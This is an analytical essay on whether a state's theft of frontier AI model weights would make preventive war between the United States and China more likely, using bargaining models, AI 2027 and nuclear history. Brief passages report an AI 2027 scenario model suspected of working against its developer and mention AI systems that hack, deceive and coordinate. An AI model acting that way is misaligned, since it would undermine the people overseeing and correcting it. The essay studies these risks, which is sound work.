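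The theft cuts DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two in calendar time, but OpenBrain gets more done in each month as the scenario goes on. Early in 2026, when its research multiplier is 1.5, six months of its work equals about nine months of ordinary research. The multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so a two-month lead at that point equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. The theft narrows the gap for a while, but in ordinary research time the gap then grows wider than it was before.

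China is then a follower whose advantage is fading. In August some Chinese officials want to try another theft, while hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In the AI 2027 ending where the race continues, DeepCent is three months behind by November. China's leader fears that advanced AI would let the United States overthrow his government, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. The US president turns him down because the United States is winning.

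In AI 2027, the theft leads to cyberattacks, military movements and plans for air strikes, but not directly to war. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict in their summary that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". They argue that the theft itself does harm by shortening the American lead, which adds to the pressure to compete. In October 2027 an oversight committee must decide whether to keep using a model that some researchers suspect of working against the company. One of the main arguments for continuing is that DeepCent is close behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to do so. The scenario therefore gives more support to the idea that a theft would make a race more reckless than to the idea that it would start a war.

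It also depends on uncertain assumptions. The theft matters so much because China is six months behind until then and automated research makes every month more valuable. The confrontation happens because Washington learns of the theft quickly. Dean assumes the US government would find out within a month, but the ten people he polled put the chance of that at 46.9% on average. He raised the figure slightly because he expected the government to be more involved by then. In the earlier workshop poll, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. Both groups were small, and people who attend workshops on AI security may be more worried about theft than other experts.

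In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China is again more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. The same group produced both scenarios, so the second is better read as a variation on the first than as independent support for it.

### What carries over from arguments about superintelligence

Most writers who apply the commitment problem to AI focus on a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. They fear that this state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on all its rivals and keep doing so. In these arguments, the state that is behind is usually the one tempted to attack.

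Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to any rival's bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks their argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
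- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, such as cyberattacks or missile strikes (about 60%).
- The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

He multiplies these to get about a 25% chance that threats or attacks will delay American development. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China causes such a delay and the United States doesn't back down. The danger of a wider war is presumably greatest in that case.

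Delaney expects China to act because of a commitment problem. The United States might promise to leave China alone before gaining a decisive advantage, but international pressure could no longer make it keep that promise afterwards. He suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would restrict itself that much. He also gives reasons for China to show restraint. Even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and China would fear that an attack on American soil might escalate.

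Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by taking the arguments for an American race to superintelligence at face value. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and other states understand this, a nuclear-armed rival should see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They call such an attack preemptive, although in Fearon's and Powell's terms it would be preventive. They add that in a war game about a race to transformative AI, the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

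Their argument also depends on an extremely rapid leap in AI capability. If AI raised military power gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects or see the danger early enough to intervene. To give a decisive advantage, the leap would also have to be able to undermine nuclear deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman discuss theft mainly as an alternative to attack. Rivals who can steal the results of an American project may be able to keep pace with it, but those who can't may turn to force. Gathering the project into a few highly secure sites to prevent theft would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike. The idea that theft might relieve a follower's fear is hard to reconcile with the alarming view, which focuses on the fear that theft would create in the leader.

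The commitment problem applies more easily to theft. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them, and identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is an extreme form of the commitment problem. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders change, and even the same leaders may want more as dominance comes within reach. Both would apply to a follower that had stolen a model. If the follower denied the theft, it could also hardly make public promises about how it would use the model.

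Other parts of the argument are weaker when applied to theft. A state that alone built superintelligence would have something no rival had, but the victim of a theft can still run the stolen model. Theft alone could bring the follower level with the leader's models, but not ahead of them. For its chance of winning a war to rise as high as 0.7, the follower would need to be better than the leader at something else, such as mass-producing weapons or getting new technology into its forces. A leader might believe this of a more centralised rival, but it would be an additional assumption.

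Specialists disagree about how likely a preventive war over AI is, even in the case of superintelligence. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and work led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette and Demelash treat the risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as dependent on several variables, not as a direct consequence of the technology.

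### A theft that nobody knows about

A leader can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about. This objection rules out a deliberate attack by a leader that has detected the theft, but two other dangers remain.

The follower knows what it has stolen and may know that its advantage won't last. In the running example, a follower with a 0.7 chance of winning would want at least 63% of the stakes. A leader that still thought the follower's chance was 0.4 would rather fight than concede more than 46%. If the follower waited, its advantage would fade, so it might start a war that the leader did not expect.

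Suspicion alone could also provoke the leader. The same threshold of a little over one in three applies to a leader that suspects a theft but thinks the follower has not yet used the model. An innocent follower would find it very hard to prove that it did not have the weights.

Ordinary progress could feed such suspicions. Axios reported that a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, drew attention in June 2026 for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. A leader that saw a rival improve this quickly might not know whether the cause was good research, distillation or theft. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind partly because of talent, but also because of loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation that illicitly extracts American companies' innovations. A government that already thinks its rival is catching up by illicit means may be quick to suspect it of stealing a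 model too.

Secrecy could have the same effect. Dean expects that after stealing a model, China would fear sabotage, so it would close off its research and watch its employees much more closely. But a follower might take the same precautions without having stolen anything, and a leader watching for theft could easily mistake them for evidence of it.

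## The view that theft keeps the balance from shifting

The balance of power may shift even without theft, because the leader's models are improving. If the follower can't keep up, power will move towards the leader, and the follower will have a reason to fight while it still can. A theft that let the follower keep pace would then prevent a large shift of power. Katzke and Futerman come close to this view when they suggest that rivals who can't steal the results of an American project may turn to force. People who argue that theft would cause a dangerous jump assume that the balance would otherwise stay roughly where it is.

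### The follower's reason to fight

In the running example, the leader would win a war with probability 0.6. Suppose its next models will raise this to 0.9, so that the follower's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A war now is worth 36% of the stakes to the follower. After the rise, the leader can insist on 81%, leaving the follower at most 19%. That is 17 points less than the follower can expect from fighting now, so a patient follower that sees the rise coming will fight. This is the commitment problem again, with the leader as the state that can't bind itself.

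Some specialists take this danger seriously. Much of their work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and may be unable to destroy a rival's programme. They still think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself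 at great speed.

### Following fast instead of attacking

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in the same collection that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI projects. They might prefer a "fast follower" strategy, in which American companies do the pioneering work and China exploits the results. China could then let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. An attack might look counterproductive, since it would halt the research that China hoped to exploit. Espionage would presumably be a priority under this strategy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private laboratory had built.

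Mueller raises this only as a possibility, in a chapter mainly about deterring attacks on AI projects. He also assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that countries will then need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. Those years would give a fast follower time to catch up. If new models could change the military balance within months, waiting would be much riskier.

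Some evidence supports the espionage part of the strategy. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. But China would probably also spy on American laboratories if it planned to race or to attack.

Unlike any agreement, theft gives the follower some protection that doesn't depend on the leader's promises. Mueller considers whether the United States might reassure China by sharing technology or allowing joint development between American and Chinese firms, but he points out that governments can abandon such arrangements. A follower that already has a copy of the weights does not have to trust the leader to keep sharing them, and in that sense theft avoids the commitment problem.

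### How long a lead could last

Theft can keep the balance from shifting only if it stops the leader from getting far ahead. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it probably would. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. A leader would therefore need a very large lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival could keep closing the gap by stealing the leader's weights.

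Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this argument holds only if the thief is good enough at using and improving the model. They add that AI systems may increasingly supply some of that expertise, including advice on how to run a stolen model. They also doubt that companies could secure their weights against a capable state within a few months.

They make this argument to show that racing to AGI would bring less benefit than its supporters expect, and they don't conclude that theft would make war less likely. They then argue that a state at risk of falling behind might turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. A follower could therefore choose theft, attack or both, and the argument about levels does not show which it would prefer.

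Rendall and his co-authors repeat the idea that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. They cite *Against racing to AGI*, which two of them wrote, and an August 2026 New York Times interview with Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The interview dealt with AI systems that hack, deceive people and coordinate with one another, and with whether companies can control them, according to CSET's notice of *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026), so espionage was probably not her main subject.

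Slower forms of leakage may already be narrowing the American lead. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that the lead is six to nine months and would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers did not distill American models, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so the 18-month estimate may be too high.

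### How likely a theft would have to be

A follower that is considering war can't be sure that its spies will succeed. Let *q* be the chance that a theft works and holds the leader's chance of winning at 0.6. If the theft works, the balance doesn't change and the follower can keep up to 46% of the stakes in peace. If it fails, the leader rises to 0.9 and the follower can keep at most 19%. For a patient follower, waiting is therefore worth at most

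0.46*q* + 0.19(1 − *q*) = 0.19 + 0.27*q*.

War now is worth 0.36 to the follower. Waiting is better if *q*, the follower's estimate of the chance that its spies succeed, is above 0.17/0.27, or about 0.63. A follower that puts that chance at 70% therefore keeps the peace, while one that puts it at 50% goes to war.

A theft that was certain to work could have the same effect even if it cancelled only part of the leader's 30-point rise. It would have to cancel about 19 points, or 63% of the rise, to keep the leader's chance of winning from going above about 0.71. The follower can remain behind the leader as long as the shift is too small to make war worthwhile.

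The threshold of 0.63 is the most favourable to peace, because it assumes the follower keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. If they shared the saving equally, *q* would have to be above about 0.81. If the leader kept all of it, even a theft that was certain to work would only make the follower indifferent between peace and war. A more destructive war would lower the threshold. If fighting would destroy 20% of the stakes and the follower kept the whole saving, a one-in-six chance of successful theft would be enough.

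One successful theft may not be enough, because a stolen model falls behind as the leader trains better ones. If each attempt has an 80% chance of working and the follower has to succeed every time, its chance of succeeding twice is 64%, just above the threshold, but its chance of succeeding three times is only 51%. In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence expects to get only one good opportunity. A follower in that position could not count on theft to keep the balance from shifting for long.

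The calculation also assumes that the follower must choose between war and peace before it knows whether the theft has worked. If it could find out while its chance of winning a war was still 0.4, it would do better to try the theft first, whatever the odds, and fight only if the theft failed. With *q* at 0.7, a follower that had to decide in advance would keep the peace, but one that learned the result early would go to war 30% of the time, so theft would sometimes only postpone the war.

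### What better security would do

If this view is right, improving a laboratory's security could make war more likely. Suppose that new defences cut the chance of a successful theft from 80% to 50%. The follower can then expect about 33% of the stakes from waiting, down from about 41%. It can expect 36% from war, so it now has a reason to attack even though the leader has done nothing aggressive.

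A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, applies similar reasoning to the race itself. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Better security therefore raises the stakes and gives each side more reason to race. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and does not claim that better security would do more harm than good.

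No government is likely to leave its laboratories open to theft to calm a rival. If Chinese intelligence could easily steal a model's weights, criminals or terrorists might be able to steal them too, and the leader couldn't control who took them. Mueller describes a related conflict over physical attack, in which a state can't make its AI facilities as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. The leader could instead improve its security and offer the follower some other protection against being left behind, but this would again raise the problem of whether the follower could trust the leader's promises.

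### The United States in the follower's place

American strategists usually picture their own country as the victim of theft, but Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. His CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) also recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI.

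Stokes's possible interventions range from diplomacy, espionage and cyber operations to military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and he would consider strikes even before China had developed it, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). But he also describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, from the French technology site Developpez.com. He wants the government to plan for strikes but does not recommend them. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future.

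In the running example, a follower that expects to fall behind has the same two options, force and theft. Force would gain it the most before the leader's rise, when war would bring it 36% of the stakes. Once the leader has reached 0.9, war would bring it only 9%, and theft is the more promising way to recover. An American government that trusted its spies to steal a Chinese AGI would have less reason to bomb data centres beforehand. Stokes doubts that it could rely on them yet. He concedes, 华侨网 reports, that American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets for decades, so *q* in the example would be low.

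### Why the timing of a theft matters

The main objection to this view is that the theft may come too late. In the calculation above, the follower steals the model before the leader has pulled ahead, so the leader never loses anything it had. The leader would have no reason to fight even if it knew the theft would work, because war would bring it 54% of the stakes and it could keep up to 64% in peace at the existing balance.

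The same theft can lead to war if the leader's chance of winning has already reached 0.9. A war now is worth 81% to the leader. If the theft takes effect and the leader's chance of winning drops back to 0.6, the follower can insist on 36%, leaving the leader with at most 64%. The leader would lose 17 points by waiting, the same amount the follower would have lost by waiting for the leader to rise. A patient leader that sees the drop coming will fight. Mueller also notes that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that had developed AGI and wanted to preserve its advantage.

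Both dangers begin at the same threshold. If war would destroy 10% of the stakes, a rise of more than about 11 percentage points in the leader's chance of winning gives the follower a reason to prevent it. Once that rise has happened, a theft that would fully reverse it gives the leader a reason to fight. If the leader had gained less than 11 points when the theft occurred, it would not have a reason to fight.

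The leader may prefer war even if it is unsure that a theft will succeed. At 0.9, it can keep up to 91% of the stakes in peace without a theft and up to 64% after a successful one. War gives it 81%, so war is the better choice once the leader puts the chance of a successful theft above about 37%. Before the leader's rise, the follower needed that chance to be at least 63% to be willing to wait. A chance high enough to keep the follower from fighting early would therefore be more than high enough to make the leader prefer war later.

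A late theft that the leader expects doesn't reassure the follower either. Once the leader has reached 0.9, it can secure 81% by fighting, so the follower can't count on more than 19%, however good its spies are. The follower would do better to fight at the beginning and get 36%. A late theft could make the follower willing to wait only if it expected to keep the theft secret until the stolen model was in use.

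The theft could also move the balance too far. Mueller's fast follower lets the other side win the race because it expects to make better use of the technology. If it is right, a stolen model might raise its chance of winning above 0.51 instead of just holding it at 0.4, and the leader would then have a reason to attack even though it had never pulled ahead. China's expected advantage in using the technology, which makes it content to follow, would therefore give Washington a reason to fear a theft.

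The two governments may not agree on which of these situations they are in. Stokes distinguishes a phase in which one state is about to reach AGI from a later one in which it alone has AGI, but he warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or its arrival is hard to observe. A follower might steal a model to keep up, believing that the leader was only about to pull ahead. A leader that believed it already had a commanding advantage would see the same theft as a loss large enough to justify war.

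## The view that war would cost too much whatever the shift

The numbers used so far are based on a war that would destroy about a tenth of what the leader and the follower were disputing. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could destroy far more than either could hope to win. Fearon set out the commitment problem in a 1995 article. Thirty years later, in a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argued that AI will not let one nuclear power disarm another or shield itself from a nuclear attack. If he is right, neither building the best model nor stealing it would shift power enough to justify a war.

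### Why AI would not end mutual vulnerability

Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, because other writers have predicted that each will bring a military revolution. He begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and less because of their explosive power. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on its forces, its economy and its allies. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but still can't make North Korea stop building them.

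A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear reply. AI could take this capability away from a rival only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at nearly the same moment. Even a clever plan would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time. A real plan could survive some failures, but nobody could rehearse it against the actual enemy to find out how many. An AI system could simulate the attack, but only by relying on assumptions that nobody could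 check, so even a favorable forecast would give a leader little reason for confidence.

The defender could also make the task harder by building decoys or keeping bombers in the air. It could move its launchers at random, which would prevent an attacker from predicting their positions by reasoning alone. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Cyberattacks on a rival's command systems might disable its weapons for a time, but the attacker would then have to physically destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and relying on printed tables of random codes.

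Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can soon overwhelm any tracking system by adding more missiles and decoys. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Smugglers already move huge volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could control people's minds, but he considers it fanciful and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the worst problems if such an AI existed.

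Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain that deterrence would hold, though they see good reasons why it might. Nuclear weapons rely on old technology, nobody can hack them directly over a network, and physics limits how far away a submarine can be usefully detected by sound. But frightened governments might try to preserve their deterrents by letting more people order a launch, or by installing a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Such measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. Fearon similarly concedes that efforts to restore a threatened second strike could create new dangers. Mutual vulnerability might therefore survive advanced AI but become more dangerous.

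Fearon doesn't discuss model theft, but his argument readily applies to it. If the leader can't disarm the follower with its best model, the follower can't disarm the leader with a stolen copy. The theft might give the follower better drones, cyber weapons and factories, but none of these would let it invade a country that could still destroy its cities.

### What nuclear weapons do to the bargain

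In bargaining terms, nuclear weapons limit how far a state's odds of prevailing can shift on matters it considers vital. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war prevails. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces. A stolen model might help the follower win battles at sea, but it would not make the leader care less about its territory or survival.

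Nuclear weapons also raise the cost of war. In the running example, no shift is large enough to cause war if fighting would destroy more than 37.5% of the stakes. A nuclear exchange could cost each side many times the value of what they were disputing, so even a small chance of one matters. To see how small, suppose that a war has a chance *e* of ending in a nuclear exchange. Each side would then get nothing from the dispute and would also lose *K* times the value of the stakes. Otherwise the war goes as before and destroys 10% of them. If *p*′ is the follower's chance of winning after the theft, a patient leader fights only if

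0.54(1 − *e*) − *Ke* > 1 − [0.9*p*′(1 − *e*) − *Ke*].

The left-hand side is what the leader can expect from a war now, and the right-hand side is the most it could keep in peace once the follower had grown stronger. The table uses illustrative figures to show the chance of a nuclear exchange above which the leader would rather wait.

| Loss from a nuclear exchange beyond the stakes (*K*) | The follower's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | The follower's chance rises from 0.4 to 1 |
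|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

If a nuclear exchange would do each side damage worth five times what they are disputing, a 4% chance of such an exchange is enough to stop the leader from attacking, even when the theft is about to make the follower certain to win.

These figures assume, as Powell's condition does, that the leader keeps everything that peace saves. Earlier, when the follower kept the saving instead, a much smaller shift was enough to cause war. A high enough nuclear risk removes the reason for war in that case too. With *K* at 5, war is worth less than nothing to the leader once the chance of a nuclear exchange passes about 10%. The leader would then do better to give up the whole prize than to fight for it, so no shift of power could make war worthwhile.

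The argument is weakest in the first row. A government that believes its survival is at stake may feel it has little else to lose, which puts *K* close to zero. It might then accept a risk of nuclear war well above 10%. Fearon's view therefore depends on leaders believing that a rival with better AI could not destroy them or take over their country.

### When preventive attack would be most likely

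Burdette and Demelash, of RAND, reach a conclusion close to Fearon's by comparing three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which they think the danger depends:

- the nature of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well the various preventive strategies would work;
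- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger.

Three of these have close counterparts in the bargaining model: the size and speed of the shift, whether war can stop it, and the cost of war. The fourth differs more, because the states in Fearon's and Powell's models always expect a stronger rival to demand more, while Burdette and Demelash allow for a leader who expects the rival to be restrained or friendly. Such a leader would have less reason to attack even if the shift was large.

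They find preventive attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the changes to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the shift without starting a general war. According to passages that Clark quotes, leaders who believed all this might "roll the iron dice" and attack.

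The prospect of a successful theft can give the follower a reason to wait. But *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's work, keeps their finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Theft is one of the quickest ways a monopoly could end, so an attack by a leader whose best model had just been stolen would be one of the less improbable wars they consider.

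The bargaining model may explain Burdette and Demelash's finding. A state that already has a monopoly can expect to do well in a war, so it has more to lose by waiting. A state that fears someone else's monopoly would be fighting from a weaker position to prevent something that might never happen. Both states would still face the nuclear risk, which may be why Burdette and Demelash think war unlikely in either case.

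### The statistical record

Preventive motives are fairly common in the history of war. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major wars between states and estimates that 29% were preemptive, preventive or both. Because the sample includes only wars, the figure doesn't measure how often a coming shift of power passes without one.

The theory is hard to test directly because it concerns what leaders expect, while most data record the power that states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, a rival became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the basic mechanism, but such a forecast would presumably miss a sudden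 gain such as a secret theft, so the result is better evidence about changes that leaders can see coming.

The initial balance between the two sides may also matter. The main sample in Schub's poster *Unfair Fights* consists of 113 observations of rivals with nuclear programmes. Schub measured relative strength by military spending and used a form of regression suited to rare events. The estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16% for a pair about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq between 1976 and 2002, and about 37% for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq between 1987 and 2000.

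Schub's explanation is that a state loses less by fighting a weak opponent than a strong one, so a smaller shift is enough to make an attack worthwhile. He considers this good news for the United States and China, which are more evenly matched. It would be less reassuring if AI first gave one of them a commanding lead in conventional power. If a theft then threatened that lead, the leading state would be in a position more like that of the United States facing Iraq, except that its rival would have nuclear weapons.

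Experiments also suggest that costs matter. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, a rising power made an offer, and a declining power either accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning increased between the stages. As the theory predicts, there were fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars under at least some conditions on the first offer. The players responded to costs in the direction Fearon expects, though losing money in a laboratory is very different from losing a city.

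### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is probably the closest historical parallel to a stolen model that the thief has not yet put to use. The state running the programme is not yet much stronger, but its rivals expect it to become so. In *Conventional Wisdom?*, Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes and armed conflict across countries from 1945 to 2001 and found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of attack.

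Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have the bomb, and tested several explanations statistically. A programme was more threatening to its rivals, and an attack more likely, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers.

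That last result seems to count against the view that costs prevent war, because states that felt threatened enough were willing to accept substantial costs. But none of the targets in this study had nuclear weapons, and retaliation without them is a much smaller cost than the one Fearon has in mind.

Most of the cases are raids. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway or the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Israel's two surprise attacks, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, each destroyed the only main site of the country's nuclear programme. The raid on Iraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and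 a French civilian, but neither attack led to a major war.

Governments have also drawn back from attacking nuclear programmes. President Kennedy considered attacking China's in the early 1960s. The options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. In 1982 and 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, looked for ways to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant. She approved one plan but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea, and William Perry, then secretary of defence, later said it had been "prepared to risk a war". Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military costs. But he admits that many of the practical considerations he discusses, which include costs and the chance of success, made no significant difference in his statistical work with Kreps.

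In about 2012, Fuhrmann thought a strike on Iran was much less likely to succeed than Israel's earlier raids, because Iran had spread its nuclear programme over several sites, including Natanz, Isfahan and one near Qom. Israel and the United States nevertheless bombed all three in June 2025, and Iran, which did not have nuclear weapons, replied with missile attacks on Israel and on an American base in Qatar. The strikes fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that governments may attack a rival's programme they see as a grave threat, even when they are unlikely to end it and almost certain to face retaliation.

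### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

The record looks different when the target already has the bomb. Fuhrmann reports that some influential Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969. Neither country attacked. Libya wanted to attack Israel's Dimona reactor after the 1981 raid on Iraq but could not find a partner. Iraq carried out the only attack in this group when it fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and they missed by a wide margin.

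Fearon would expect this pattern, and deterrence may be even stronger now than it was in the American and Soviet cases. In 1969 China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and in the early 1950s the Soviet arsenal was also new and small. Today the United States and China would each face a far larger force.

The wider history also supports this view. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* describes a near absence of large, direct conventional wars between nuclear states. But it also points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums preparing for such a war, so their governments evidently did not trust nuclear weapons alone to prevent one.

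A leader facing a theft would also risk nuclear retaliation from the start, unlike most states that have attacked nuclear programmes. Israel could attack Iraq before Iraq had a bomb, and the raid was meant to remove the future danger of nuclear retaliation. The follower in a model theft already has nuclear weapons when it steals the model, so the leader has no safe period in which to act, even if the follower needs a year to make use of the copy.

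Still, only a few of these cases involve nuclear-armed targets, and in none of them did a government believe that its rival was about to gain superintelligence. The risk factors Fuhrmann and Kreps identified also apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea, have divergent foreign policy interests and distrust each other's systems of government. Nuclear weapons may explain why these pressures have not led to an attack so far, but that doesn't show what would happen if a government thought its deterrent was about to disappear.

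### Leaders may be wrong about AI

Fearon's argument concerns what AI could do, but leaders act on what they expect it to do. Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

Brundage argues that such mistakes might be more common than they were during the Cold War. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas, military contacts and agreements that made deterrence fairly stable. AI developers regularly overtake one another within weeks or months, so a government may think it has very little time before a point of no return. Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, which encourages each side to assume the worst about the other's progress. Brundage therefore fears that a government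 might act on incomplete information.

A false alarm about theft could be enough to start a war. Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that when a state might be arming in secret, its rivals may attack without clear evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more often they will attack states that are not arming. But their argument also supports Fearon's case, because a preventive war against a nuclear power with copies of the weights in many places would probably not be effective.

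Only certain kinds of mistaken belief would lead to war. Suppose the leader wrongly expects the follower to use a stolen model to neutralise the leader's nuclear weapons next year. The leader would then expect a larger shift of power, but the follower's existing missiles could still destroy its cities today. The leader would attack only if it thought that losing its deterrent was nearly as bad as a nuclear war, or if it had also convinced itself that the follower would not retaliate. Desperate governments have misjudged in this way before. Mueller mentions Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse.

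Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence. States have always been hostile to one another, but they have rarely gone to war, particularly in the past 80 years, and leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He therefore advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival already feels insecure. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to exaggerate it, and they have more influence than the US government over how it is portrayed.

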